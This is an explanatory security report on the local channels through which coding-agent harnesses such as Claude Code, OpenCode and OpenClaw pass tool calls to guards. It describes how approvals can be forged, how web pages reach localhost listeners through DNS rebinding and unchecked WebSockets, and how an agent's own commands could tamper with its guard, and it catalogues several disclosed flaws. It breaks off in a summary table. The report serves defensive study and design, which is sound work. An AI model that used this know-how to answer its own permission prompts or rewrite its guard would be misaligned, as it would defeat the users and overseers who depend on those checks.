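# Trust boundaries and spoofing risks in the local channels that oversee AI agents

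## How an agent's tool call reaches its guard

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a surrounding program called a harness. The model only produces text, which can include requests to read a file, change one or run a command. Each request is a tool call. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) also defines a coding agent as a model combined with a harness that runs it in a loop, and counts Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode among the mainstream harnesses.

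Some tool calls delete files, install packages or send data elsewhere, and a user may want them checked before they run. A harness can pass a proposed call to a guard, which is another program, or a person using one, that allows or refuses the call. The harness and guard communicate over a local connection called an oversight channel. An approval is any message that the harness treats as permission to go ahead. Safety depends on the channel as much as on the guard, because even a guard with excellent judgement gives no protection if some other program can answer in its place.

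### One test run in Claude Code

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The model edits a file, then outputs a tool call to run the project's tests. The call specifies the tool Bash, which runs shell commands, and the command `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests.

Claude Code checks for hooks before it runs the command. A hook is a command or web request, set by the user or an administrator, that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. Claude Code has more than thirty such points, called events. PreToolUse matters most for oversight. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it comes after the model has filled in a call's arguments and before the harness acts on them. Each hook can filter on the tool's name and arguments, so that a hook for file deletions doesn't start for a test run. Anthropic describes the argument filter as best-effort and recommends permission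 rules, a separate list in the settings, for hard limits.

A matching hook receives a JSON object, which is plain text arranged in named fields. Cut down to its main parts, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm test" },
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01"
}
```

The full object also holds a session identifier, the path of the conversation's transcript and a short description of the command, such as "Run test suite". The model writes that description, so a guard that shows a person nothing else gives them only the agent's own account of what it is about to do. The command doesn't fully specify what will run either, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under `test`.

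The guard can return one of four decisions, or none.

| Answer | What Claude Code does with `npm test` | Where the guard's stated reason goes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| allow | Runs it without a permission prompt, unless a rule or a built-in exception requires one | The debug log |
| deny | Cancels the call | The model, which can try something else |
| ask | Shows the user a permission prompt | The user |
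| defer | Ends the turn with the call pending, so that the program that started Claude Code can collect an answer and resume; works only in non-interactive runs | The debug log |
| no decision | Continues with its normal permission checks | Nowhere |

A hook program expresses most of these by printing JSON. It can also use its exit status, the number a program returns when it ends. Status 2 blocks the call, and status 0 with no output means no decision. A lack of output therefore doesn't count as approval or refusal, and the fact that it isn't a refusal matters when a guard crashes.

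*YUL* is a working example of such a guard. It checks the software packages that an agent adds to a project against the public package registry, and blocks outdated or non-existent versions. In Claude Code, it blocks a call by exiting with status 2, and the harness gives the model YUL's message in place of a result. In OpenCode, a plugin runs the same program and throws an error to stop the call. Sharma and colleagues tested YUL with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent first wrote an outdated version in 42 of 144 valid runs, and in 39 of those 42 it ended on the latest release after YUL's refusal. This is good evidence that a refusal reaches the model and changes what it does next. The experiment didn't test the security of the channel, because nobody tried to forge YUL's answers.

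Besides its verdict on a tool call, a PreToolUse hook can return `updatedInput`, which replaces the call's arguments, and `additionalContext`, which adds text to what the model reads. Whoever controls the hook's answer can therefore let a call through, change the command, and address the model. However, Claude Code applies its permission rules to the replacement command, not the original.

When several hooks match the same call, they run in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, the most restrictive answer takes effect, with deny the most restrictive, followed by defer, ask, and allow. A false "allow" from one hook therefore cannot cancel a real "deny" from another. Anthropic also states that the user's permission rules still apply after a hook returns "allow", so a matching deny rule blocks the call and a matching ask rule brings up a prompt.

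Mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside Claude Code's own process, are an exception. A mod can answer after the hooks have finished. On a machine with no administrator-managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, it can approve a call that a hook blocked, so installing a mod there means trusting it to overrule the guard.

### When the guard is a person or a second model

If no hook decides, the next step depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the command `npm test` with its description and offers up to four choices: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this form, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no. Choosing not to be asked again saves a rule for later sessions in that repository, normally in `.claude/settings.local.json` at its root. The safety of that saved approval depends on who can write to the file.

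In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this default for Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic has since made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In many sessions the review now happens on a server as part of the model request, not over a local channel. A hook's "deny" still blocks the call, and its "ask" normally still brings up a prompt. Local guards are increasingly an addition that users and organisations make to the built-in review to enforce their own rules.

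### The forms a channel can take

Every program runs under a user account, which determines which files the program may read or change. Programs on the same computer can communicate through its networking software without any data leaving the machine. They use an address called localhost and a port, a number that separates one service from another. A program that waits for these connections is a local listener. File permissions do not cover ports, so by default an ordinary program under any account can connect to a localhost port, and the connection itself does not show which account the program runs under.

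The simplest channel is a command hook, which needs no address. Claude Code starts the guard as a child process, writes the JSON to its standard input and reads the answer from its standard output, both over private pipes between the two programs. The guard runs with all of the user's permissions, and whether a shell interprets its command line depends on how the user wrote the hook.

On macOS and Linux, the child process also has no access to the user's terminal, so a command hook must open its own window or contact another program to consult a person. If it contacts another program, the hook only relays messages, and the connection to that program is the channel that needs protecting.

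An HTTP hook sends the same JSON in a web request and reads the decision from the response body. Anthropic's example is a validation service on port 8080 of localhost, with a secret token in the request header. This suits a guard that stays running and serves several sessions. It also makes the guard a small web server, so other programs may be able to connect to it.

A guard can listen on a socket file, which appears as a path in the file system. Clients connect through that path, so on Linux and macOS ordinary file permissions can keep other accounts out. The guard can also find out from the operating system which account is connecting. Named pipes on Windows serve a similar purpose and have their own access lists. Claude Code has no hook type for socket files, but a command hook can connect to one.

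A WebSocket begins as a web request and then stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. This suits an editor extension or companion window that must display questions as they arrive. Scripts on ordinary web pages can also open WebSockets, so the listener has to check where each connection came from.

Finally, the harness can send its permission prompt to another application. A non-interactive Claude Code run can send permission questions to a function in the application that started it, or to a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Deferring a call is slower. Claude Code stops, and the application collects the answer in its own interface. When Claude Code resumes, the hook runs again and can return "allow".

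When a permission request is relayed to an outside application, hooks on the separate PermissionRequest event, which fires when Claude Code is about to ask for permission, run at the same time as the application, and the first decision prevails. Deny rules still apply, but an early approval can stand despite a later refusal, whereas for PreToolUse the strictest answer prevails.

Part of the route may lie outside the computer. Claude Code's Remote Control feature, for example, connects a web interface to a session on the user's machine. Anthropic says the traffic is encrypted, passes through its servers, and uses several short-lived credentials that each serve one purpose. The files and commands stay local, but the connection's security also depends on systems outside the user's machine.

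### Private pipes and public addresses

When the guard runs as a child process, the harness creates both ends of the pipe when it starts the guard, so no third program has an address to connect to. With a port or a socket file, the two programs start separately and find each other by number or name. The guard must then check whether the program that connected is really the harness. The harness has the same problem, because a successful connection shows only that some program currently holds the address.

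Client impersonation means connecting to a listener while posing as its legitimate client. Server impersonation means holding the address where a client expects its legitimate server. The first program to claim a port holds it, so another program can take the guard's port when the guard is not running. The guard can use a token in the request to verify that the harness is genuine, but a plain token does not prove the guard's identity to the harness.

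With pipes, the guard's identity depends on the file system, because Claude Code starts whatever program its settings name, at whatever path they give. A program that can change the settings or replace the hook's script can therefore subvert the guard without breaking into the pipe. Claude Code also normally picks up edits to hooks while a session is running. A hook on its ConfigChange event, which covers changes made by an outside program, can stop most such changes from taking effect, but only while that hook is itself intact.

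### Who might interfere

Five parties could plausibly tamper with an oversight channel. The table lists what each could do on an ordinary desktop computer before the guard adds any defences. An origin, in the first row, is the combination of scheme, host name and port that a browser uses to tell one website from another.

| Party | What it can do by default | What limits it by default |
| :- | :- | :- |
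| A web page open in the user's browser | Attempt some requests and WebSocket connections to localhost ports | The browser's own checks; it generally cannot read an ordinary web response from another origin without that server's permission, and it cannot reach pipes or socket files |
| Another user's process | Connect to localhost ports, and claim a port that is free | File permissions on the user's private files and on properly protected socket files |
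| A same-account process | Connect to the user's ports and socket files; read and change the user's settings, hook scripts and stored tokens | Files that only an administrator can change, and extra protections on some systems for passwords and the memory of other programs |
| The contents of a repository | Supply settings that define hooks, and text that may steer the model | Nothing happens until a program loads the files or the model reads them; many harnesses first ask whether the user trusts the folder |
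| The agent's own commands | Once they run, everything that a same-account process can do | The guard's decision beforehand, and a sandbox if the user has turned one on |

Protection against hooks that come with a repository depends on how the harness runs. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run hooks from settings files until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder. In a non-interactive run, it shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so the repository's hooks run immediately. Anthropic advises reviewing the settings files before such a run or turning hooks off for it. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a comparable safeguard. In an untrusted folder, it ignores the project's settings file and asks before every tool runs, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*.

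The agent's own commands are the hardest to place on one side of a trust boundary. Anthropic notes that a shell command, once the user has approved it, can write anywhere the user's account can. A guard on one tool may also miss the same action done through another. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook stops the file-editing tools from changing a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, but the agent could still change that file through the shell. A sandbox closes much of this gap by having the operating system restrict the files and network addresses a command can reach. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, and leaves the other tools to the permission rules. Without a sandbox, account permissions do not separate the user's editor from a test script the agent started, because both run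 under the same account, as the guard usually does.

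## Three views of where the trust boundary lies

An agent's test script runs with the same powers as the user's editor. People who build and study coding agents disagree about whether that is a flaw, and they draw the trust boundary in different places. Microsoft defines a security boundary in Windows as a separation between "security domains with different levels of trust", such as ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. The security trainer Adam Shostack writes in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that he would normally call this a "trust boundary".

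Vendors use trust boundaries to sort bug reports. Microsoft states, for each boundary on its list, whether it intends to fix flaws that let someone cross it. A developer who draws the boundary around the whole user account is therefore also deciding to close reports of attacks that stay inside that account.

Supporters of same-account trust regard programs running under the user's account as already trusted, and see approvals as protection against accidents. Supporters of listener authentication want every local listener to check who is connecting, as it would on a network. Supporters of guard separation want the guard to run with authority that the agent's commands don't have.

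### Same-account trust

Browser makers have worked this view out in detail because people keep sending them reports of attacks that begin with a hostile program already on the computer. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, says "there is no way for Chrome (or any application) to defend" against someone who can run software under the user's account. That person can replace the browser's program files, change its settings and read all the user's data. Any check that Chrome made would run from files the attacker could edit first. The FAQ applies the same reasoning to remotely controlled malware and to a user who leaves a debugging port open to anyone.

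*Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge team, discusses reports that other programs on the same computer can get saved passwords even though Edge encrypts them on disk. On Windows, the programs a user starts normally run at the same privilege level, and any of them can run code inside another at that level, so a hostile program can collect the passwords from Edge's memory. The team calls the encryption mainly a deterrent and puts much of the blame on the "extremely loose process separation" of desktop operating systems. It says it excludes these attacks only until better protections exist, so its position depends on how desktop systems currently work.

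The same reasoning applies to an oversight channel. Suppose malware running under Ana's account is designed to delete her `shop` project. It could pose as the guard and approve a deletion that the agent has proposed, or it could delete the folder itself. Authenticating the guard prevents the impersonation, but the malware can still delete the folder directly, and Ana may now believe that her approvals protect her from malware.

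OpenClaw's developers apply this view to their agent, an assistant that runs on its user's computers and takes instructions through chat applications. Its central program, the gateway, applies the policy and can pass commands to paired computers called nodes. According to the *Security trust model*, each gateway supports one trust boundary, which means one user or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can change OpenClaw's configuration folder counts as "a trusted operator".

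OpenClaw's developers give approvals a limited role in this scheme, calling them "guardrails for operator intent". According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, approvals "reduce accidental execution risk" but do not form an authentication boundary between users, and an approved command can change any files the account or sandbox permits. By default, a trusted single operator gets no approval prompts for commands on the host computer, which the developers describe as intentional. They advise anyone who needs protection from hostile users to run separate gateways under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

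None of this depends on trusting the model. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection (text that manipulates a model into following someone else's instructions) unless the injection also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. But in its threat model, OpenClaw also tells designers to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the resulting damage. On this view, sandboxes and separate accounts have to provide that protection.

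The developers of OpenCode, one of the harnesses that YUL works with, draw the line in nearly the same place. OpenCode's *Security* describes the permission system as "a UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, and says it is not designed for isolation. For isolation, the developers recommend running OpenCode in a virtual machine or Docker container. Users who turn on the optional server are responsible for securing it. If they don't set a password, the server prints a warning and accepts unauthenticated requests. The developers also exclude malicious configuration files, because users control their own configuration.

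That last reason is weaker for a coding agent than for a browser, because a project's configuration often arrives with code that a stranger wrote. *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user first opens a folder, Codex shows a dialog. If the user accepts it, Codex loads the project's configuration, which can run code immediately. PromptArmor objects that the dialog warns about prompt injection, when the user is deciding whether to trust the folder. The reply to its report was that the end user is "already accepting the risk", which is a fair answer only if the user knew what the risk was.

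### Listener authentication

The argument from the shared account holds only if the caller already has the user's powers. Web pages and other users' programs can reach a localhost port without those powers. So can some sandboxed apps, which may have permission to use the network but can see only a small folder of their own. Other sandboxes block localhost. Any caller that lacks the user's powers could gain from forging an approval. An advertisement in Ana's browser cannot delete her `shop` folder, but the harness can, and a listener that accepts every caller would let the advertisement use the harness's powers.

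Browser makers exclude local attackers from their threat models but work hard to contain websites. A 2018 draft of Microsoft's list of security boundaries, as Threatpost reported, had eight entries, including the web browser, the user session and AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for apps. In that draft, Microsoft therefore promised to defend against attacks from web pages, other users' sessions and sandboxed apps. Chromium's developers accept reports of web pages that steer Chrome's AI features into harmful actions, even though they do not treat the guardrails on model output as a security boundary.

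One of the Edge team's cases shows how an apparently local bug can cross a trust boundary. Edge had briefly stored an installer in the user's Downloads folder. Programs often load helper files from the folder they start in, and a website can trigger a download to the Downloads folder. A bug report that begins with a malicious file already on the disk would normally fail Microsoft's test. The team judged that the choice of folder was the bug, because a website with none of the user's powers could have put the file there.

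Agent developers have made a similar mistake with ports. In May 2026, the security company Oasis Security disclosed that any website a developer visited could send commands to agents through the local server of Kanban, a project board for the coding agent Cline. The server listened only on 127.0.0.1, the numeric form of localhost. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the design rested on an unstated assumption that nothing outside the computer could reach this address. Oasis had earlier documented the same pattern in OpenClaw, and the magazine took the repetition as a sign that treating localhost as a trust boundary is a systemic error across coding agents. Two products are limited evidence of a systemic error, but two separate projects did make the same assumption, and it is an easy one to make. Trey Ford of the security company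 Bugcrowd told the magazine that someone needs to audit "every AI tool that opens a local listener", because a patch to Cline fixes only Cline.

According to OpenCode's *Server*, the server listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and the password is optional. A client can start a shell command, change the configuration or answer a pending permission request, so an attacker who gains access doesn't need to trick the user into approving anything. *Server* also describes the ordinary terminal interface as a client of a server that starts along with it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenCode's security policy, which describes the server as strictly opt-in. Users who don't know that the server is running are unlikely to secure it.

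Supporters of listener authentication can accept everything that Chromium's developers say about malware. A secret token in Ana's home folder doesn't stop a program that can read the folder, but it does stop the web page and the other user, the callers this view is about.

### Guard separation

On the same-account view, an agent's shell commands are already trusted, even though the guard exists to check them. Suppose the guard allows Ana's `npm test`, and the test run includes a script that the model wrote ten minutes earlier. Without a sandbox, that script can tamper with the guard or answer the next permission question itself, so one bad approval may make the later ones meaningless.

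Chromium's developers can reasonably decline to defend against a hostile program running under the user's account, since a browser user rarely means to run one. An agent's user, however, routinely runs unfamiliar code, and the agent reads text from strangers that can influence which commands it proposes. Norman Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 as the confused deputy, a program that "serves two masters" and cannot separate the authority it has from each. In a harness, one master is the user, and the other may be whoever wrote a web page or tool description that the model read.

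Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardy's idea this way in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, the fullest recent case for guard separation. They build on principles for protecting shared computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Under least privilege, every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. A test run needs access to the project folder but not to the guard's settings. Under fail-safe defaults, "the default situation is lack of access", and someone has to grant each permission. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely invert this, because an agent inherits all of the user's access when it is installed. OpenClaw is a clear example, since it runs host commands without a prompt by default.

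Complete mediation means that "[e]very access to every object must be checked for authority". A hook that covers the file-editing tool but leaves the shell unchecked doesn't meet this requirement. Separation of privilege favours a mechanism that takes two keys to unlock, and an agent that can both propose an action and answer in the guard's place holds both keys. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted mechanisms to be small, because ordinary use doesn't reveal the errors that open unwanted access paths, and easy to use, so that people apply them correctly out of habit. An approval dialog that nobody can understand fails the ease-of-use requirement, because its users will learn to click through it.

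Hegelich and colleagues condense their position into a rule: "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority." An agent that can rewrite its own policy files or unload its guards has, in their words, "already escaped mediation". Their design, ActiveSecHarness, has four levels of authority called rings:

- Ring 0 is a guard that checks every tool call and that no agent can rewrite.
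- Ring 1 is the human user, who sees a decoded and explained version of risky commands.
- Ring 2 holds coordinating agents and reviewers, which work under short-lived permissions.
- Ring 3 holds worker agents, which stay inside the project folder and are offline by default.

Permissions travel as signed tokens. Each token has a scope, which lists the tools, folders, programs and network addresses it covers, how long it lasts and how many calls it allows. When one agent starts another, the new token is valid only if

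Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent).

The new agent's permissions must be a subset of the old one's, so an agent cannot gain authority by delegating its work.

Hegelich and colleagues tested the guard on 252 prepared tool calls, 132 of them attacks and 120 ordinary software work. The guard blocked 124 of the attacks and none of the ordinary calls. Three of the eight misses were harmless, because the design never passed those commands to a shell. After the team wrote five new rules for the remaining gaps, the guard blocked all 132 attacks, but the rules were written to fit those cases, so the result is little evidence of how the guard would handle new ones. The comparison with a language model as judge is also weak evidence against model-based guards, because it used a small model with four billion parameters. That model blocked every attack but refused 118 of the 120 ordinary calls, and the team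 expects a frontier model to do much better.

The test measured the guard's decisions on prepared records of calls, so it doesn't show whether a running agent could get at the guard's files or keys. The design keeps the audit log's keys outside the project folder and relies on the operator to protect them, which is much of the difficulty when a small monitor runs on one person's laptop.

In a second experiment, the team wrote twelve five-step attacks and tested them against an idealised policy that judged each step on its own. The policy missed four. In one, an agent read a secret and wrote an encoded version into a shared notes file, which a second agent read and sent to a permitted website. Each step looked acceptable, so even perfect authentication of every approval would not have stopped the attack. The version of the guard that tracked where data had come from stopped all twelve attacks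 and allowed all twelve ordinary workflows.

Other critics make a related point about particular products. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists "Insufficient Privilege Separation" among OpenClaw's weaknesses, because one agent both takes in untrusted input and carries out highly privileged actions, with access to the same memory for both. The company wants a division inside the agent. A separate guard would limit what a manipulated agent could do, but it would not fix that problem.

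Some of the best support for guard separation comes from Chromium's developers, who otherwise take the opposing view. They generally don't count it as a security bug when a user gets around a company's policy settings in Chrome, because the user controls the machine. They make an exception for ChromeOS, where the browser is built more deeply into the operating system and Chromium can offer stronger guarantees. So a restriction can hold against someone acting from the user's account if something beneath that account enforces it.

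Separation has limits too. It protects the guard's answers from tampering but doesn't make them more accurate, so a guard that the agent cannot touch may still approve `npm test` without checking what the script contains. A user could also get much of the same benefit by confining the agent so tightly that a bad command can't damage anything valuable, which is roughly what OpenCode's developers recommend.

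### Where the views meet

OpenClaw's developers trust the user's account but still authenticate their local channel. An April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the link between its background service and its Mac application, which communicate through a socket file that only the owner can open. The application checks that the caller runs under the same account, and the caller must also answer a fresh challenge using a secret token. The token is stored in a file in the user's configuration folder. Other users cannot read it, but a process running under the same account normally can. This arrangement keeps out callers with fewer privileges than the user and admits those that OpenClaw's developers already trust. Same-account trust is therefore compatible with listener authentication, and the dispute is mostly about developers who treat that trust as a reason to skip authentication.

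OpenClaw also uses binding, which ties an approval to one exact request. The approval covers the precise command, its arguments and its working folder, and the gateway rejects the run if the caller changes any of them afterwards. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind the script file and refuses the run if the file changes between approval and execution. Its developers call this part best-effort. Binding helps with honest mistakes as much as with attacks, so it is useful even to someone who sees approvals only as accident prevention.

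All sides also agree that operating-system isolation is stronger than a prompt. They differ, often without noticing, on where the guard ends up. A user who follows OpenCode's advice and puts the whole program in a container protects the rest of the computer, but leaves the permission system inside with the commands it is supposed to check. OpenClaw can require approval when a sandboxed agent asks to run something on the real host, which puts the guard outside the sandbox, so a user who turns on both the sandbox and the prompts has something close to guard separation.

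Much of the disagreement arises because people have different attackers in mind. The table compares the three views on each of the five parties that might interfere with a channel.

| Party | Same-account trust | Listener authentication | Guard separation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A web page | Outside the boundary, though OpenCode leaves the securing of its optional server to the user | The main concern | Outside the boundary; a separate guard must still check its callers |
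| Another user's process | Outside; separate accounts are the recommended division | A main concern | Outside |
| A same-account process | Inside, and the case on which the argument rests | A token in the user's files won't stop it | Outside the guard's authority |
| The contents of a repository | The user's responsibility once they accept the folder | Not addressed directly | Untrusted, and must not set the guard's policy |
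| The agent's own commands | Inside once they run; isolate the whole agent if that is too risky | Same as any other same-account process, unless a sandbox hides the token | The main concern |

### The questions of fact that divide them

Some of the dispute is about who should bear responsibility, which measurement can't settle. The rest depends on five factual questions.

- Which callers can reach the listener? On a computer with one user and a browser that blocked every request from a web page to localhost, listener authentication would matter mainly for sandboxed apps. Each working route from a website to a local agent makes the case for it stronger.

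- What does a forged approval give to a program that already runs as the user? For files in the home folder it adds nothing. It may add a good deal where the agent has reach that the program lacks, as when OpenClaw's gateway sends commands to other computers. Hegelich and colleagues recount the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which attackers planted a malicious copy of a tool on one developer's machine and then went through an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers. There, control of one developer's machine was only the beginning, and the AI tool helped the attackers get further.

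- How well does the operating system separate one user's programs? Microsoft's 2018 draft named the process as a boundary, yet its Edge team describes ordinary Windows programs running code inside one another. The two statements fit together if the boundary applies only to access that Windows has not authorised, and Windows authorises a great deal between programs of the same user. If desktop systems became stricter, Chromium's claim that no application can defend itself would weaken.

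- Do agents interfere with their own oversight when nobody has told them to? If an agent's commands tamper with a guard only when an outsider has planted instructions, filtering what the agent reads might be enough. If agents also do it in pursuit of an ordinary task, the guard needs protection even in a project with no hostile text in it.

- What do users think an approval protects them from? OpenCode's developers regard the prompt as an aid to awareness, and a user who understands it that way loses little when another program can forge one. A user who takes the prompt for a lock may let the agent run near files that they would otherwise have moved. Frequent prompts make careful reading less likely, and Anthropic lets users pre-approve safe commands in Claude Code partly for that reason.

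## Can a web page reach a service on localhost?

A web page can reach a service on localhost if the service doesn't check who is calling. Between June 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported this problem in ten pieces of software that coding agents or their developers use. Most of the flaws were worse than a forged approval, because they let the page start programs or type directly into the agent's session. Few concerned approvals themselves.

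### How a browser carries a stranger's request

Suppose Ana leaves a page from `https://ads.example` open while her agent works on the `shop` project. The page's script runs inside her browser, which stops it from reading her files or starting programs. The script can still send web requests through the browser, which runs on Ana's computer, so a connection to a localhost address never leaves her machine. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic won't stop that connection, and it looks like any other local connection to the listener.

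Browsers restrict such requests mainly through the same-origin rule, which normally lets a script read responses only from its own origin. A guard at `http://localhost:8080` has a different origin from Ana's open page, so the browser doesn't let the page's script read the guard's responses.

The same-origin policy restricts reading responses from another site more than sending requests to it. Links and web forms depend on one site being able to send simple requests to another, so browsers send these without checking with the server first. If the request itself does the harm, for example by starting a program, the script doesn't need to read the response. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. Before sending other kinds of request, including those labelled as JSON, the browser sends a preliminary request to check whether the server accepts that origin. A server that rejects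 requests without the JSON label benefits from this check, while one that accepts any label may act on a forged request that skipped it.

Developers can loosen the rule with cross-origin settings, which are response headers that list the other origins allowed to read the server's responses. They often need to, because an interface on one port and a server on another count as different origins. The easiest setting is a wildcard that allows every website, which lets the page Ana has open send JSON requests to the server and read the responses.

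WebSockets fall outside the same-origin rule. When a script opens one, the browser puts the page's origin in a header and leaves the decision to the server:

```
Origin: https://ads.example
```

The script can't change this header, so a server can rely on it when the caller is a browser. But if the developer never wrote code to compare the header, any website can connect and both send and read data.

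DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin rule by changing the address a name refers to. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `ads.example` into numeric addresses, and whoever owns the name controls the translation. An attacker can serve a page from an ordinary address and then point the same name at 127.0.0.1. An origin includes the name but not the numeric address, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its responses. The server can still detect the attack from the Host header, which in every request contains the name the browser used. Ana's own tools would have used `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`.

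### The flaws, June 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic patched two of the ten on June 13, 2025. One was in Claude Code's extensions for code editors, which opened a WebSocket server to exchange information with the terminal program. The server accepted connections from any origin without authentication. The extension chose its port at random, but a script can try many ports. According to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, a website could read any file through VS Code and see which files were open. It could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open (a document that mixes text with runnable code) and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, it could get the user's text selections and lists of open files and syntax errors. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) calls the flaw critical and says the attack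 needs only a visit to a website, which fits the file reading but seems too strong for running code.

The other flaw was in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its web interface runs in the developer's browser, and a local program called a proxy starts the server under test and passes messages to it. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to a lack of authentication between the interface and the proxy. The proxy would therefore start a program for any caller, including a website.

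Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, described how a web page could reach the proxy through DNS rebinding or through a 19-year-old flaw in how browsers handle the address 0.0.0.0, which can lead to the user's own machine. Developers who followed the official quickstart guide got the vulnerable configuration, because the guide told them to run a command that started the proxy in the background. The documentation warned them to use the tool only on trusted networks such as localhost, but that couldn't protect them from an attack that arrived through localhost.

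An unnamed researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on March 26, 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it again on April 18. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.14.1, 79 days after the first report. The proxy now requires a session token, a new secret created for each run, and checks both the Origin and Host headers. Lumelsky compares the token to the one in Jupyter's notebook server and prefers such defaults to documentation warnings, which protect only the people who read them.

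AgentAPI, which gives other programs a web interface to Claude Code, Codex and several other agents, was vulnerable to DNS rebinding until August 2025. Wiz's *CVE-2025-59956*, an AI-generated summary, attributes this to insufficient checks on the Host and Origin headers. A website could read the agent's message history, which may contain source code and secret keys. According to Wiz, the flaw did not give the website control over the agent.

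In December 2025, the MCP project dealt with the same weakness in its official TypeScript and Python software kits, which developers use to build servers. Both kits included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. A server on localhost that used HTTP without authentication was vulnerable unless its developer had turned the protection on. The two flaws, CVE-2025-66414 and CVE-2025-66416, didn't affect servers that communicate over pipes.

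According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), OpenCode automatically started an unauthenticated web server that let any local process run shell commands with the user's privileges. Permissive cross-origin settings let any website do the same. A page in Ana's browser could have sent its own command without forging an approval for `npm test`. OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026) says the flaw was reported by email on November 17, 2025, with no response. NVD published its entry eight weeks later, in January 2026.

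NVD lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.0.216. That version narrowed the cross-origin settings, which blocked arbitrary websites but still let local processes send commands to the server. Version 1.1.10, also released in January, no longer opened the server by default, but anyone who turned it on still got a server that accepted commands from any local process. OpenCode later added an optional password. A user who relies on NVD's "fixed" label and turns on the server without a password is still exposed to local processes.

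A separate flaw in OpenCode's web interface let a malicious website run its own script inside the interface's localhost origin and, from there, run commands on the computer, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026). Stricter cross-origin settings don't stop this, because the script runs in an origin that the server already accepts.

OpenClaw's gateway had a password, but a website could still take over the gateway through a flaw that Oasis Security disclosed in February 2026 and called ClawJacked. The gateway limited how often callers could guess the password, except from localhost. It also approved new devices from localhost without asking the user. Both exceptions applied to a web page that connected through the user's browser. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day. Of all the cases, this one most directly shows how trust in localhost can undo authentication that a developer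 has already built.

Cline's Kanban board, which Oasis reported on in May, had no password. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it had three WebSocket endpoints, or separate addresses on the server, and none checked a connection's origin or required a token. The first sent each caller a snapshot of the workspace, including file paths, git history and the user's chat with the agent. The second let a caller write text into the agent's terminal, which the agent treated as if the user had typed it. The third controlled running sessions, so a web page could stop them. By default, Cline also let its agent run shell commands without asking for approval, so a page could plant text that led the agent to run them.

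Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, its tool for prototyping groups of agents. When a web-browsing agent opened a malicious page to summarise it, the page's script connected to AutoGen Studio on the same machine and made it start a program. This worked because AutoGen Studio ran any command the connection supplied. Turning on a login didn't prevent the attack, because the login code skipped the relevant addresses on the assumption that the code behind them would do its own check, and that code had none.

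AutoGen Studio did check the origin, and Microsoft says the attack passed this check because the agent's browser was on the same machine. But a browser normally reports the origin of the page, wherever the browser runs, so a page from an outside site should have failed. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation, so the test page may also have come from a local address, which could explain the result. The evidence that authentication was missing is stronger. Microsoft fixed the code before it reached any published package, so only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main code branch were at risk.

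The latest case is OpenYak, a desktop program for running agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-46409 Detail* lists almost every flaw described so far, including a lack of authentication, no checks on a request's origin or content type, and a wildcard cross-origin setting. A web page could shut the service down, copy the chat history, or run shell commands through an agent with pre-approved shell access.

| Software | Missing or weak check | Severity score | Fixed in | Date |
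| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code editor extensions (CVE-2025-52882) | WebSocket origin; authentication | 8.8 | 1.0.24 (VS Code), 0.1.9 (JetBrains) | Fixed June 13, 2025 |
| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | Authentication; origin; host | 9.4 | 0.14.1 | Fixed June 13, 2025 |
| AgentAPI (CVE-2025-59956) | Host; origin | 6.5 | 0.4.0 | Fixed August 13, 2025 |
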